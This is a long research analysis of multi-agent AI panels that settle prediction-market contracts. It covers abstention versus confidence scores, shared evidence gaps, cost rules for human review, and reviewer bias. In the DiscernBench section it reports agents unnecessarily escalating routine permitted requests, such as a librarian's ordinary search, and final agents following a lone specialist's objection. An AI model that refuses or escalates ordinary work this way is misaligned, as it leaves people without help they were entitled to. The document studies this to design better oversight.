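|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Models in the AGENTABSTAIN benchmark declined flawed tasks about 60% of the time on average. Agents that abstain together at that rate still leave more unanimous errors than agents that abstain independently 30% of the time.

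Real agents would probably fall between the two extremes. If their abstentions had a correlation of 0.60, like the errors in the market study, the panel's unanimous error rate could be about 4.1% at an abstention rate of 30%. This assumes that the agents abstain together on a random 60% of the questions with missing evidence and independently on the rest.

### Why a shared packet makes joint abstention likely

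Agents that read the same packet all face the same gap. All three agents noticed the gap in the S&P 500 and Medicaid examples, and none did in the Powell example. Kota chose these examples from unanimous errors, so they are more uniform than a random sample would be. Still, they resemble the model in which agents notice a gap together or not at all.

Agents with the same packet can also make similar mistakes when their instructions differ. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. They judged whether a text supported a claim and could revise their verdicts after reading each other's arguments. Across six datasets, the correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic's errors were more independent on some datasets, where their correlation with the advocate's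 fell as low as 0.29.

Ji then tried seven sets of rewritten instructions. On a test of 120 claims, the panel got 49 wrong with the original instructions and every rewrite. In 40 of those, the text supported the claim but the panel decided it did not, which resembles the mistaken NO in Kota's examples. Ji's agents were copies of one model and their discussion may have made them more alike, so the figures can't be used to predict how a panel of different models voting separately would perform.

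More agents given the same packet would be missing the same information. Ji suggests using different models or giving each agent different evidence, but did not test either.

Different models may abstain on different questions. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user insisted in some prompts that a claim was true. When the evidence was neutral, this made gpt-oss abstain 41 percentage points more often and Qwen3.5 21 points more often, but barely changed Gemma's rate. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording. The study counted replies that the model could not confirm the claim as abstentions, which may explain part of the increase.

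A model like Nemotron would do little to help a panel detect gaps. In the invented probability model where agents abstain independently, replacing one agent with one that never abstains raises unanimous errors from 2.5% to 3.6%.

Models from different companies can also behave alike. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

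Having each agent run its own search deals with the missing evidence more directly, because one agent may find what another misses. Gupta (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran a question-answering system ten times on each of 739 questions about software products. When two runs diverged, the first difference arose at the retrieval stage in 43.9% of cases, more often than at any other stage. Even copies of one model would therefore probably collect different documents if they searched separately.

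The extra documents have to add something new. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that adding five documents of different genres raised single models' accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points. Duplicates and paraphrases helped much less. Three searches that all return copies of the same news story would leave the panel with nearly the same gaps.

The invented model can also compare ways of using three searches. Suppose no search can find the evidence for 10% of questions, and each search independently misses it on one ninth of the others. Each search still misses the evidence on 20% of all questions. As before, agents abstain independently and the program settles only 3-0 votes.

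| Retrieval | Unanimous errors | Review load |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one shared packet | 2.5% | 28.7% |
| Three searches, one packet per agent | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| Three searches, one combined packet | 1.3% | 21.6% |

Giving each agent its own packet of search results halves the unanimous errors but creates many more reviews, since one failed search can prevent a correct unanimous vote. Combining the results into one packet removes as many errors and reduces the number of reviews, because every agent can use whatever any search finds.

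This comparison somewhat favours the combined packet because it assumes that agents read a packet three times as long equally well, when they might overlook the decisive passage. The agents also share any gap left in the combined packet. If they abstained together, the combined packet would leave 2.6% unanimous errors, compared with 5.1% for a single search.

### Errors that stay hidden

An abstain option can't expose an error if the packet looks complete to every agent. The Powell packet contained ten articles on the right subject, and it is harder to recognize a gap in related documents than to recognize that no documents are relevant. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found that models trained to label claims "not enough information" often failed on related but insufficient evidence if their training examples had obvious gaps. Training on a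 mixture of examples reduced the problem but did not remove it.

*Sufficient Context* found that models abstained less often with retrieved text than without it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a competition on checking real-world claims in which no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. So a panel may abstain reliably when a search returns nothing, but still answer when it returns ten articles that lack the crucial fact.

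A false document can also make a packet look complete. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on a passage whose right answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, mixed with four passages that contained no answer. The models often failed to abstain. If the agents on a market panel share a packet, one article with the wrong price could mislead them all in the same way.

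An error also stays hidden if every agent misreads the evidence or the question and is confident in its reading. If all three agents had taken "Star" to be a performer's name, for example, none would have had a reason to look for more lyrics. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that models from different companies can confidently make the same errors. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, GPT-4.1's confidence scores averaged 0.84 to 0.93 and Claude's averaged 0.70 to 0.87. The sample is very small, and the paper presents this analysis as exploratory.

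When all three agents are confidently wrong, the program receives the same 3-0 vote with or without an abstain option. It can detect these errors only with a further check, such as the one in *Unanimously Wrong*, which gives the panel opposing evidence to see whether it keeps its answer.

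## Abstaining compared with reporting low confidence

An abstain option may be unnecessary, because agents forced to choose can report doubt through confidence scores like those in the market study. An agent that notices a gap in the packet could vote NO with a confidence of 0.6, and the program could send questions with low confidence scores to a person even when the vote is 3-0.

### How many unanimous errors low confidence flags

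The market study's figures support this objection. Kota averaged the three agents' scores on each question and divided the questions at the median, 0.91. Among the unanimous answers, 97.87% of the 563 above the median were right, compared with 75.42% of the 415 below it. The low group therefore contains about 102 of the 114 unanimous errors.

Sending the low-confidence group to a person catches 89% of the unanimous errors, at about four reviews per error. But with the 211 split votes added, the total review load rises from 17.7% to 52.6%.

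An operator with less money for reviews would send reviewers only the answers with the lowest confidence. Kota also reports accuracy when the system settles the top 50% or 75% of questions, ranked first by whether the votes were unanimous and then by average confidence. These figures imply the counts below.

| Least confident unanimous answers sent to a person | Errors caught | Share of the 114 | Reviews per error |
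|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 26 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 384 | 99 | 87% | 3.9 |
| 415 | 102 | 89% | 4.1 |
| All 978 | 114 | 100% | 8.6 |

The confidence score separates a reliable group of answers from an unreliable one, but it ranks answers poorly within the unreliable group. About 30% of the 87 least confident answers were wrong, and so were about 25% of the next 297. To catch half of the errors, an operator would have to review about 210 answers in addition to the split votes.

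Low confidence can also flag errors that an abstain option would probably miss. In the Taylor Swift example, the agent that misread the question gave its NO a confidence of only 0.75. The panel's average confidence could have exceeded 0.91 only if the other two agents averaged more than 0.99.

Kota set the 0.91 cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same questions. This is less of a problem than it could be, because the cutoff is a median and so doesn't depend on which answers were right. Still, nobody has tested the cutoff on new questions, and a panel of other models could need a very different one.

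### How well stated confidence works elsewhere

Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The counts in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.78 for average confidence on the market study's unanimous answers, if answers in the same band count as ties.

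That is near the top of the range Cacioli (2026) found for single models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. Cacioli asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ran from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three DeepSeek models scored between 0.716 and 0.769, but GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.582. These models answered from memory, so the results may not apply to agents that read a packet.

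A confidence score can rank answers well even if its probabilities are inaccurate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open problems in geometry. The probabilities were inaccurate, but the AUROC was 0.714. An operator can correct for inaccurate probabilities by using questions with known answers to choose the cutoff, but changing the cutoff can't improve a poor ranking.

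Models are often overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many coding tasks it would complete. A more accurate model is not always the safer choice. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, meaning that another model's stated confidence matched its own accuracy more closely.

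An operator could instead ask the same model several times and measure how often it repeats its answer. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 94 multiple-choice cases, with 20 runs of each model per case. The table gives the AUROC for the confidence stated in the first run, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and a score that combines this share with stated confidence.

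| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Repeated sampling clearly helped only with Gemini. For the other models, the differences were small compared with the uncertainty of about ±0.1. Repeated sampling is also expensive, since a panel of three agents would need 60 calls per question.

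*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to a market panel. Six recent models searched a folder of invented financial documents and had to answer each of 41 questions and give a confidence score. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers that included a confidence score had a score of at least 80 out of 100. The grading program had marked some correct answers as wrong, and a provisional correction lowered the share to about 50%.

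The models also used the confidence scale differently. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a score of 0.90 or more, and 83% were right. A cutoff below 0.90 would have flagged none of its mistakes. Claude Fable 5's scores varied more. An operator who averages scores from different agents could first convert each score to a rank among that agent's past scores, so that a 0.93 from an agent that usually reports 0.98 is treated as low confidence.

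### When an abstention is only a hidden cutoff

Suppose an agent abstains whenever its confidence c is below a threshold t, and otherwise votes. The abstention then adds no information beyond c. A program that receives the agent's vote and c can work out whether the agent would have abstained for any t, but it can't recover c, or the answer the agent thought more likely, from the abstention alone.

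For example, let t be 0.70. If three agents each vote NO with a confidence of 0.71, the vote is 3-0 and the program settles the question. If their scores are 0.69, 0.99 and 0.99, one agent abstains and the question goes to a person. The average confidence is 0.71 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, so a program that had the scores would send the first question for review before the second.

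There is good evidence that some models abstain roughly this way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 0.77.

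To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues added a pattern to the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. The pattern distinguished questions the model was confident about from questions it was not. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it towards low confidence, compared with 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

However, the cutoff was far from sharp. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would still abstain about a quarter of the time when its confidence was 0.97. GPT-4o was also little better than chance at choosing which questions to abstain on. Under forced choice, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option to abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and abstained on 566, so it gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. Abstaining on 566 questions at random would have given up about 361 right answers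 and avoided about 205 wrong ones.

GPT-4o's confidence scores were much more informative than its abstentions, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. The prompt may partly explain the difference, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The experiment also used no documents, so it can't show how well GPT-4o would recognize an inadequate packet. But in this experiment, a program with the confidence scores could clearly have made better choices about when to abstain than GPT-4o did.

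Other models hardly ever abstain, even when they report doubt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would get one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models included GPT-5 nano, which Kota lists as one of the market study's agents. Larger penalties barely changed how often the models abstained, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding didn't help.

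Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and accepted an answer only if its stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ), the break-even point for a penalty of λ. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5 nano's average, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The cutoff prevented many bad guesses, but too few of the accepted answers were right to make up for the penalties on the wrong ones.

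The two studies differ on how readily models abstain, and the prompt probably explains much of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues urged caution in their prompt, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty. Abstention also varies by model. Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of the Llama on Kota's panel, abstained on only 4% of questions despite the cautious prompt, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

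### When an abstention can add information

An agent's confidence score expresses how likely it thinks its answer is to be right, while an abstention can indicate that its packet of documents doesn't report the outcome. For example, when asked whether a company went public last month, an agent may be 95% confident that the answer is NO, because few companies go public in any given month, and still recognize that none of its ten documents covers that month.

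In the S&P 500 example, all three agents noticed such a gap but still voted NO. The program received the votes and scores but did not use the written explanations. Kota does not report the agents' confidence on this question, so it is unclear whether a cutoff would have caught the error anyway.

An abstention is useful to the program only if it predicts errors among answers with the same confidence. Let A mean that at least one agent would abstain. The abstention then adds information if

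P(wrong | c, A) > P(wrong | c, not A).

Suppose agents unanimously vote NO on 100 questions, with an average confidence of 0.90 on each, and ten of the answers are wrong. Because the scores are identical, a reviewer can't use them to pick out the errors and would have to review about ten answers for each error found. If the agents would abstain on 20 of these questions when allowed to, and seven of the ten errors are among those 20, reviewing only those 20 takes about three reviews per error. If only two of the errors are among the 20, reviewing them is no better than reviewing 20 answers picked at random.

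If agents without direct evidence vote NO and are right 95% of the time, a person reviewing those questions would find an average of one error in every 20. Some operators would still want the reviews because they don't want to settle a contract without a source. An operator who only wants to reduce errors would do better to review other questions first.

In the market study, the 0.91 cutoff missed only 12 errors, which left few for an abstain option to catch. An abstain option had more potential to reduce human review, because the cutoff would send 313 correct unanimous answers to a person along with the 102 wrong ones, and abstentions might help tell them apart.

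Some evidence suggests that the two signals differ. Kumaran and colleagues also had each model rate its confidence in words, and this rating helped predict abstention even after they accounted for confidence calculated from probabilities. However, the rating was worse than the calculated confidence at separating right from wrong answers, so it may not have improved decisions about when to abstain.

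Cacioli compared the confidence scores stated by 20 models with the models' results on an earlier test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Across the models, how well these choices separated right from wrong answers did not correlate with how well the confidence scores did. For example, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers in the earlier test, but its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests used different questions, which could explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a model with good confidence scores may not abstain well.

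### A trial to compare the two

The comparison needs one panel to answer the same questions from the same packets in four versions, or arms.

| Arm | Each agent returns | What the program can send to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | YES or NO | Split votes |
| Forced choice plus confidence | YES or NO, and a score | Split votes and low scores |
| Abstention | YES, NO or an abstention | Split votes and any abstention |
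| Abstention plus confidence | YES, NO or an abstention, and a score for the likelier answer | All of these |

In the fourth arm, an agent that abstains still reports which answer it thinks likelier and how confident it is, so the program loses no information. The most important comparison is between this arm and forced choice plus confidence. If the fourth arm catches more errors with the same number of reviews, the abstentions contain information that the scores lack. The first arm is needed because asking for a score might change the votes.

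The experiment can reuse the evidence packets Kota saved, because the thesis's program has a setting that loads them without a new search. Running all four arms on the 1,189 questions with three agents would take 14,268 model calls. The researcher should also run the forced-choice arm twice. Some unanimous errors will become split votes in any second run, and without a repeat the other arms would get credit for catching them. The unexplained gap between the thesis's two designs suggests that repeated runs can differ a lot.

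The main measure should be the share of the first arm's unanimous errors that each other arm sends to a person. The comparison is fair only if the arms send the same number of questions to review, because an arm that sent every question would catch every error. The number of reviews in a bare abstention arm is fixed, so the researcher would count them first and then choose a confidence cutoff that produces the same number. If abstentions added 210 reviews to those from split votes, they would have to catch more than half of the unanimous errors to beat the cutoff on Kota's figures.

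The researcher should set the cutoffs on different questions from those used to test them. One way is to divide the markets into five groups, choose the cutoff on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate until each group has served once as the test. With so few errors, this is less wasteful than setting half the questions aside. The two rows from one market must stay in the same group. Otherwise a question about Stripe could help set the cutoff for a nearly identical question about Klarna. The researcher should also resample whole markets, not single rows, when calculating uncertainty.

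Even then, 114 unanimous errors would give only a rough answer. If an arm catches half of them, the 95% confidence interval for its capture rate is approximately

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 114) = 0.5 ± 0.09,

or 41% to 59%. Errors from the same market widen it. In the worst case, all the errors come in pairs that an arm either catches or misses together, which leaves 57 independent cases and an interval of 37% to 63%.

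Because every arm uses the same questions, the researcher can compare two arms error by error. Suppose abstention catches 40 errors that the confidence cutoff misses, and the cutoff catches 29 that abstention misses. Abstention then catches 11 more errors overall, a difference of about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 24 points. The trial could detect a difference of 25 points, but probably not one of 10.

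The trial would need about 384 unanimous errors to narrow the interval around a 50% capture rate to plus or minus five percentage points. At the market study's error rate, that would take about 4,000 questions, more than the 1,531 contracts from which Nel built KalshiBench. The trial would need even more questions if newer models made fewer unanimous errors or if many of the questions came from the same markets.

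## Sending mixed votes to human review

A program should escalate a question if settling it automatically would be worse, on average, than having a person decide it, given that reviews take time and reviewers make mistakes too. This means it shouldn't escalate every question on which an agent disagrees or abstains.

### Weighing a wrong answer against a review

Let w be the probability that the panel's answer is wrong given its vote pattern, and L the loss from settling a question wrongly. Let c be the cost of a review and h the probability that the reviewer gets the question wrong. The program should escalate if

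wL > c + hL,

which is the same as w > h + c/L.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a review costs $5, and reviewers get 5% of questions wrong. Escalating a question then costs $5 + 0.05 × $100 = $10 on average, so the program should escalate any question whose vote pattern gives a wrong answer more than 10% of the time.

If reviewers never made mistakes, the threshold would be c/L, which matches Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting a case. Research on learning to defer also accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system in which a rejector decides whether a classifier or a human expert should answer a question. The classifier and the expert each have their own cost. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) separates the expert's mistakes from the cost of calling the expert. Its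 optimal rule is the same as the one above, which is to defer if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than c.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) leaves out the cost of calling the expert, so its rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. It also notes that the expert may know things the model doesn't. For a market panel, the expert could have seen a price chart missing from the packet.

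The next table applies the example costs to the market study.

| Policy | Reviews | Wrong answers settled automatically | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle everything | 0 | 203 | 20,300 |
| Review split votes | 211 | 114 | 13,510 |
| Review everything | 1,189 | 0 | 11,890 |
| Review split votes and unanimous votes with low confidence | 626 | 12 | 7,460 |

With these costs, reviewing only the split votes is worse than reviewing everything, because 11.7% of the unanimous answers were wrong, which is just above the threshold. But that average combines a high-confidence group that was wrong 2% of the time with a low-confidence group that was wrong 25% of the time. The cheapest policy in the table is to review only the split votes and the low-confidence unanimous answers.

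The threshold drops to 5.5% if a wrong answer costs 1,000 instead of 100, and rises to 30% if it costs 20. A program could use a lower threshold for contracts with more money at stake. The review cost should also include delay. Kota reports that disputes at UMA go to a vote of token holders that takes 48 to 96 hours.

A human error rate of 5% may be too low for the questions that reach a reviewer, since questions that are hard for the panel may also be hard for people. If reviewers got 20% of them wrong, the threshold would be 25%. Split votes, which were wrong 42% of the time, would still be worth reviewing, but the low-confidence unanimous votes would fall just below it. If reviewers copied the panel's answer, h would equal w and no review would be worth its cost.

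An operator can estimate w by counting how often each pattern was wrong on questions with known answers. Nobody normally reviews unanimous votes, so estimating w for them requires random audits. Estimates for rare patterns are imprecise because they rest on few cases. If a pattern was wrong 3 times out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 26%, so the operator can't tell whether w is above or below the 10% threshold.

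Kota suggests training a rejector that uses the agents' outputs to decide when a person should take over. Training one requires records of reviewers' answers, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) lists the limited availability of such data as one of two main obstacles. An operator who plans to train a rejector should therefore save every answer reviewers give from the start.

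### What each pattern suggests to a reviewer

The vote pattern may also help the reviewer decide what to check first. In a 2-1 split, all three agents considered the evidence sufficient but disagreed on the answer. This suggests conflicting readings of a document or of the contract's wording, so the reviewer could start by comparing the passages each side relied on.

When two agents give the same answer and the third abstains, the evidence may have a gap. No agent disputes the answer, but one did not find enough support for it. The reviewer could check whether the two agents who answered cited a passage that reports the outcome. If all three agents abstain, rereading the packet will probably not help, and the question needs either new evidence or more time.

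No study seems to have tested these inferences. The earlier invented model, in which 20% of packets lack the evidence and agents abstain independently, gives a rough idea of how reliable they might be.

| Vote pattern | Share of all questions | Share of these with evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two votes against one | 10.9% | 39% |
| Two equal votes, one abstention | 9.6% | 55% |
| One YES, one NO, one abstention | 3.9% | 93% |
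| One vote, two abstentions | 3.9% | 98% |
| Three abstentions | 0.5% | Almost 100% |

Even in this favourable case, the first two patterns are weak clues. Almost four in ten split votes occur because agents guess differently when the evidence is missing, not because they read it differently. Two abstentions, or an abstention and a disagreement, are much stronger signs that evidence is missing.

If the agents always notice gaps together, however, two matching votes and one abstention mean the evidence is in the packet. The reviewer should look for the passage the abstaining agent missed instead of searching for a new document.

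An operator could test these inferences by having reviewers record what settled each question: a passage already in the packet, a new document, a later event, or a decision about the wording. After a few hundred reviews, a table comparing vote patterns with these records would show whether the pattern is a useful guide to what will settle a question, and whether an agent's stated reason for abstaining is a better guide.

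### Separate queues for search, delay and judgement

If the causes do differ between patterns, a single queue for all escalated questions wastes reviewers' time, because a person can't do much about an event that nobody has reported yet. An operator could use three queues instead:

- **New search:** The program searches again with different terms or queries a specialized source, then reruns the panel.
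- **Delay:** The program holds the question and checks again once the event should have happened and sources have had time to report it.
- **Human judgement:** A person decides how the contract's wording applies or which of two conflicting sources to trust.

Only the third queue always requires human review. Kota notes that Kalshi already has a committee for ambiguous cases, while its operations team handles ordinary ones.

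The cost rule can also help decide whether to search again before calling a person. Let s be the cost of the new search, g the chance that it leads to a unanimous vote, and e the error rate of those votes. If the search doesn't lead to a unanimous vote, the question goes to a person as before. The search is worth trying if

s < g(c + hL − eL).

Suppose s is 1 and e is 3.5%, the error rate on settled questions in the invented model with an abstain option. With the earlier costs, the right side is 6.5g, so the search needs to succeed only about 15% of the time.

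Rerunning the panel repeatedly is risky, however. If the packet still lacks the evidence, the three agents in the invented model all vote the same way 13.3% of the time, and 94% of those votes are wrong. Suppose the program reruns the panel up to five times and accepts the first unanimous vote. If the runs are independent, it would settle about half of these questions, nearly all of them wrongly. The program should rerun the panel only if the search found new documents, and it should send the question to a person after one or two attempts.

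Some questions may need a particular kind of reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a model to predict whether an expert will get a case right, so that the system can choose who reviews it. It trains one model for the whole team because there may be too few cases to train one for each expert. A market operator with a small team would have the same problem, and could begin with simple assignments, such as sending questions about legal wording to a lawyer.

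### How one agent can cause too many escalations

When any abstention sends a question to a person, each agent's unnecessary abstentions add to the number of reviews. If three agents each abstain independently on 5% of the questions they should answer, at least one will abstain on about 14% of those questions.

In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) measured unnecessary escalation in a different kind of task. They built 600 scenarios from sources such as accident reports and emergency-management records, and worded each scenario's request in four ways, three of which added pressure, such as urgency. A model had to comply with the request, refuse it, or escalate it to a higher authority. They tested eight models in three arrangements.

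| Arrangement | Unnecessary escalations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides directly | 3.8% | 59.1% |
| One specialist advises a final agent | 15.8% | 59.9% |
| Three specialists advise a final agent | 28.3% | 55.5% |

The middle column gives the share of requests that were escalated, out of those the agent should have handled itself. In the third arrangement, one specialist checked for policy violations, another checked for hidden harm, and another checked whether a higher authority should decide. They could revise their recommendations after seeing one another's, and then the final agent decided.

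In one scenario, a security analyst asked a librarian to find government reports and academic theses for an urgent briefing, which was a normal part of the librarian's job. Two specialists recommended complying, but the oversight specialist raised a concern, and the final agent escalated the request.

Some models often escalated when only one specialist recommended it. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time and a lone recommendation to comply 0.2% of the time, although the prompt had told the final agent not to escalate merely because the specialists disagreed. Other models behaved differently, and Llama-3.2-3B never followed a lone recommendation to escalate.

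Sheshanarayana and Magar also replaced the final agent with a majority vote of the specialists' first recommendations. Across the eight models, this lowered the average rate of unnecessary escalation from 28.3% to 14.7%. The 14.7% figure leaves out cases without a majority, such as those where all three specialists recommended different actions. Even if all of them counted as unnecessary escalations, the average would be only about 23%.

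This is a good reason to combine votes with a fixed rule instead of asking another language model to weigh them. An operator can work out in advance what a fixed rule will do with a lone abstention, but a model's response is hard to predict and may change with the next version.

A question may need human review even when only a minority of voters abstain. A lone abstention may be the only sign of missing evidence, and in the invented model, when two voters agree and the third abstains, the shared answer is right only 53% of the time. Under the cost rule, such reviews can be worthwhile even if most of them find nothing wrong.

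In *DiscernBench*, when a final agent followed a lone recommendation to escalate, it was right to do so in 11% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. These rates all exceed the 10% threshold from the earlier example, so the escalations would have been worthwhile on average if the same costs applied.

The benchmark's figures can't predict how often agents on a market panel will abstain unnecessarily. Its specialists were told to look for risks, and Sheshanarayana and Magar attribute the pattern to this design, not to panels in general. Removing the oversight specialist lowered Phi-4's rate of unnecessary escalation from 41.9% to 22.7%. Most of the models were also small or old, and each ran only once.

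### Whether the models can settle it by discussion

An operator could try to avoid some reviews by letting the agents discuss a question when they disagree. The market study tested this with a deliberation design, in which agents could revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning but could not abstain.

The agents disagreed on 187 questions in the first round. After discussion, they agreed on 58 of these, and 56.9% of those answers were right. They still disagreed on the other 129, where the system's answer was right 52.7% of the time. Accuracy across all 187 questions was 54%, slightly below the 57.8% for split votes in the design without discussion.

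A unanimous vote reached through discussion is therefore much less trustworthy than one that agents reach separately. If a program accepted the answers to those 58 questions because the agents now agreed, 25 would be wrong. With the example costs, those errors would cost 2,500, compared with 580 for having a person review all 58 questions.

Discussion was probably not the main reason the deliberation design scored only about 76% overall. Kota attributes the low score to confident agents persuading others to give up right answers. But only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed between rounds, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two right answers.

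Kota's figures also imply that the OpenAI model was right on about 75% of questions before the discussion began, although it scored 82% in the separate single-model test. DeepSeek had a similar gap. The models' independent votes were therefore less accurate in the discussion design, for unexplained reasons, and this must account for most of the fall in accuracy. The study is good evidence that discussion failed to resolve disagreements, but weak evidence that it greatly reduced accuracy.

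Discussion can work better on other tasks. Kota cites a study by Du and colleagues in which debate among three agents raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. Agents can find mistakes in arithmetic by checking each other's steps, but they can't work out the Bitcoin price for March 24 through discussion if the packet doesn't contain it.

During discussion, an agent that abstained might point out a gap that the others missed and lead them to abstain too, or it might give in and vote with them. The cautious approach is to escalate to human review any question on which an agent abstained in the first round, whatever the agents decide after discussion.

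### Whether to show reviewers the leading answer

The cost rule treats the reviewer's error rate as fixed, but that rate can depend on what the reviewer sees before deciding. A reviewer who sees that two agents voted NO may search less carefully for evidence of YES.

Medical studies suggest that this is a serious risk. In a trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model.

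Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the flawed suggestions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The group averages Patel gives, 84.9% and 73.3%, differ by 11.6 points, so the 14-point figure may include a statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases could have been larger than the average. Both groups could consult the model, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and has no comparison group without advice.

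Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have led the radiologists to trust the system.

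Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a model's output was biased, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and that showing its reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, but Kota cites earlier research by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

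A panel's leading answer will often help a reviewer when it is right, so the question is how often it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer who sees the answer makes mistakes on a share a of the questions when it is right and a share b when it is wrong. Showing the answer lowers the reviewer's error rate if

(1 − w)a + wb < h.

For example, suppose h, the error rate without the answer, is 5%, a is 2%, and b is 19%, which is h plus the trial's 14 points. Showing the answer then helps only if w is below about 18%. In the market study, the majority was wrong in 42% of split votes, and at that rate showing its answer would raise the reviewer's error rate from 5% to about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the problem is general. The program escalates questions because the panel is unreliable on them, so the panel's answers to those questions are the most likely to mislead a reviewer.

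Seeing all the votes may be less harmful than seeing only the leading answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They first made their own prediction, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers before making a final one. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further gain.

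When the advisers mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement caused confusion. This suggests that showing a reviewer the full 2-1 vote is better than showing only the winning answer. Two matching votes and an abstention might be more misleading, since the reviewer sees no opposing answer, but the experiment did not include abstentions. The advisers were also simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and participants, unlike market reviewers, could not look up the answer.

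Reviewers of larger panels also need to know how much disagreement is normal. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often at least two advisers will be on each side of a YES/NO question. For K independent advisers that are each right with probability p, and with q = 1 − p, the probability is

1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p).

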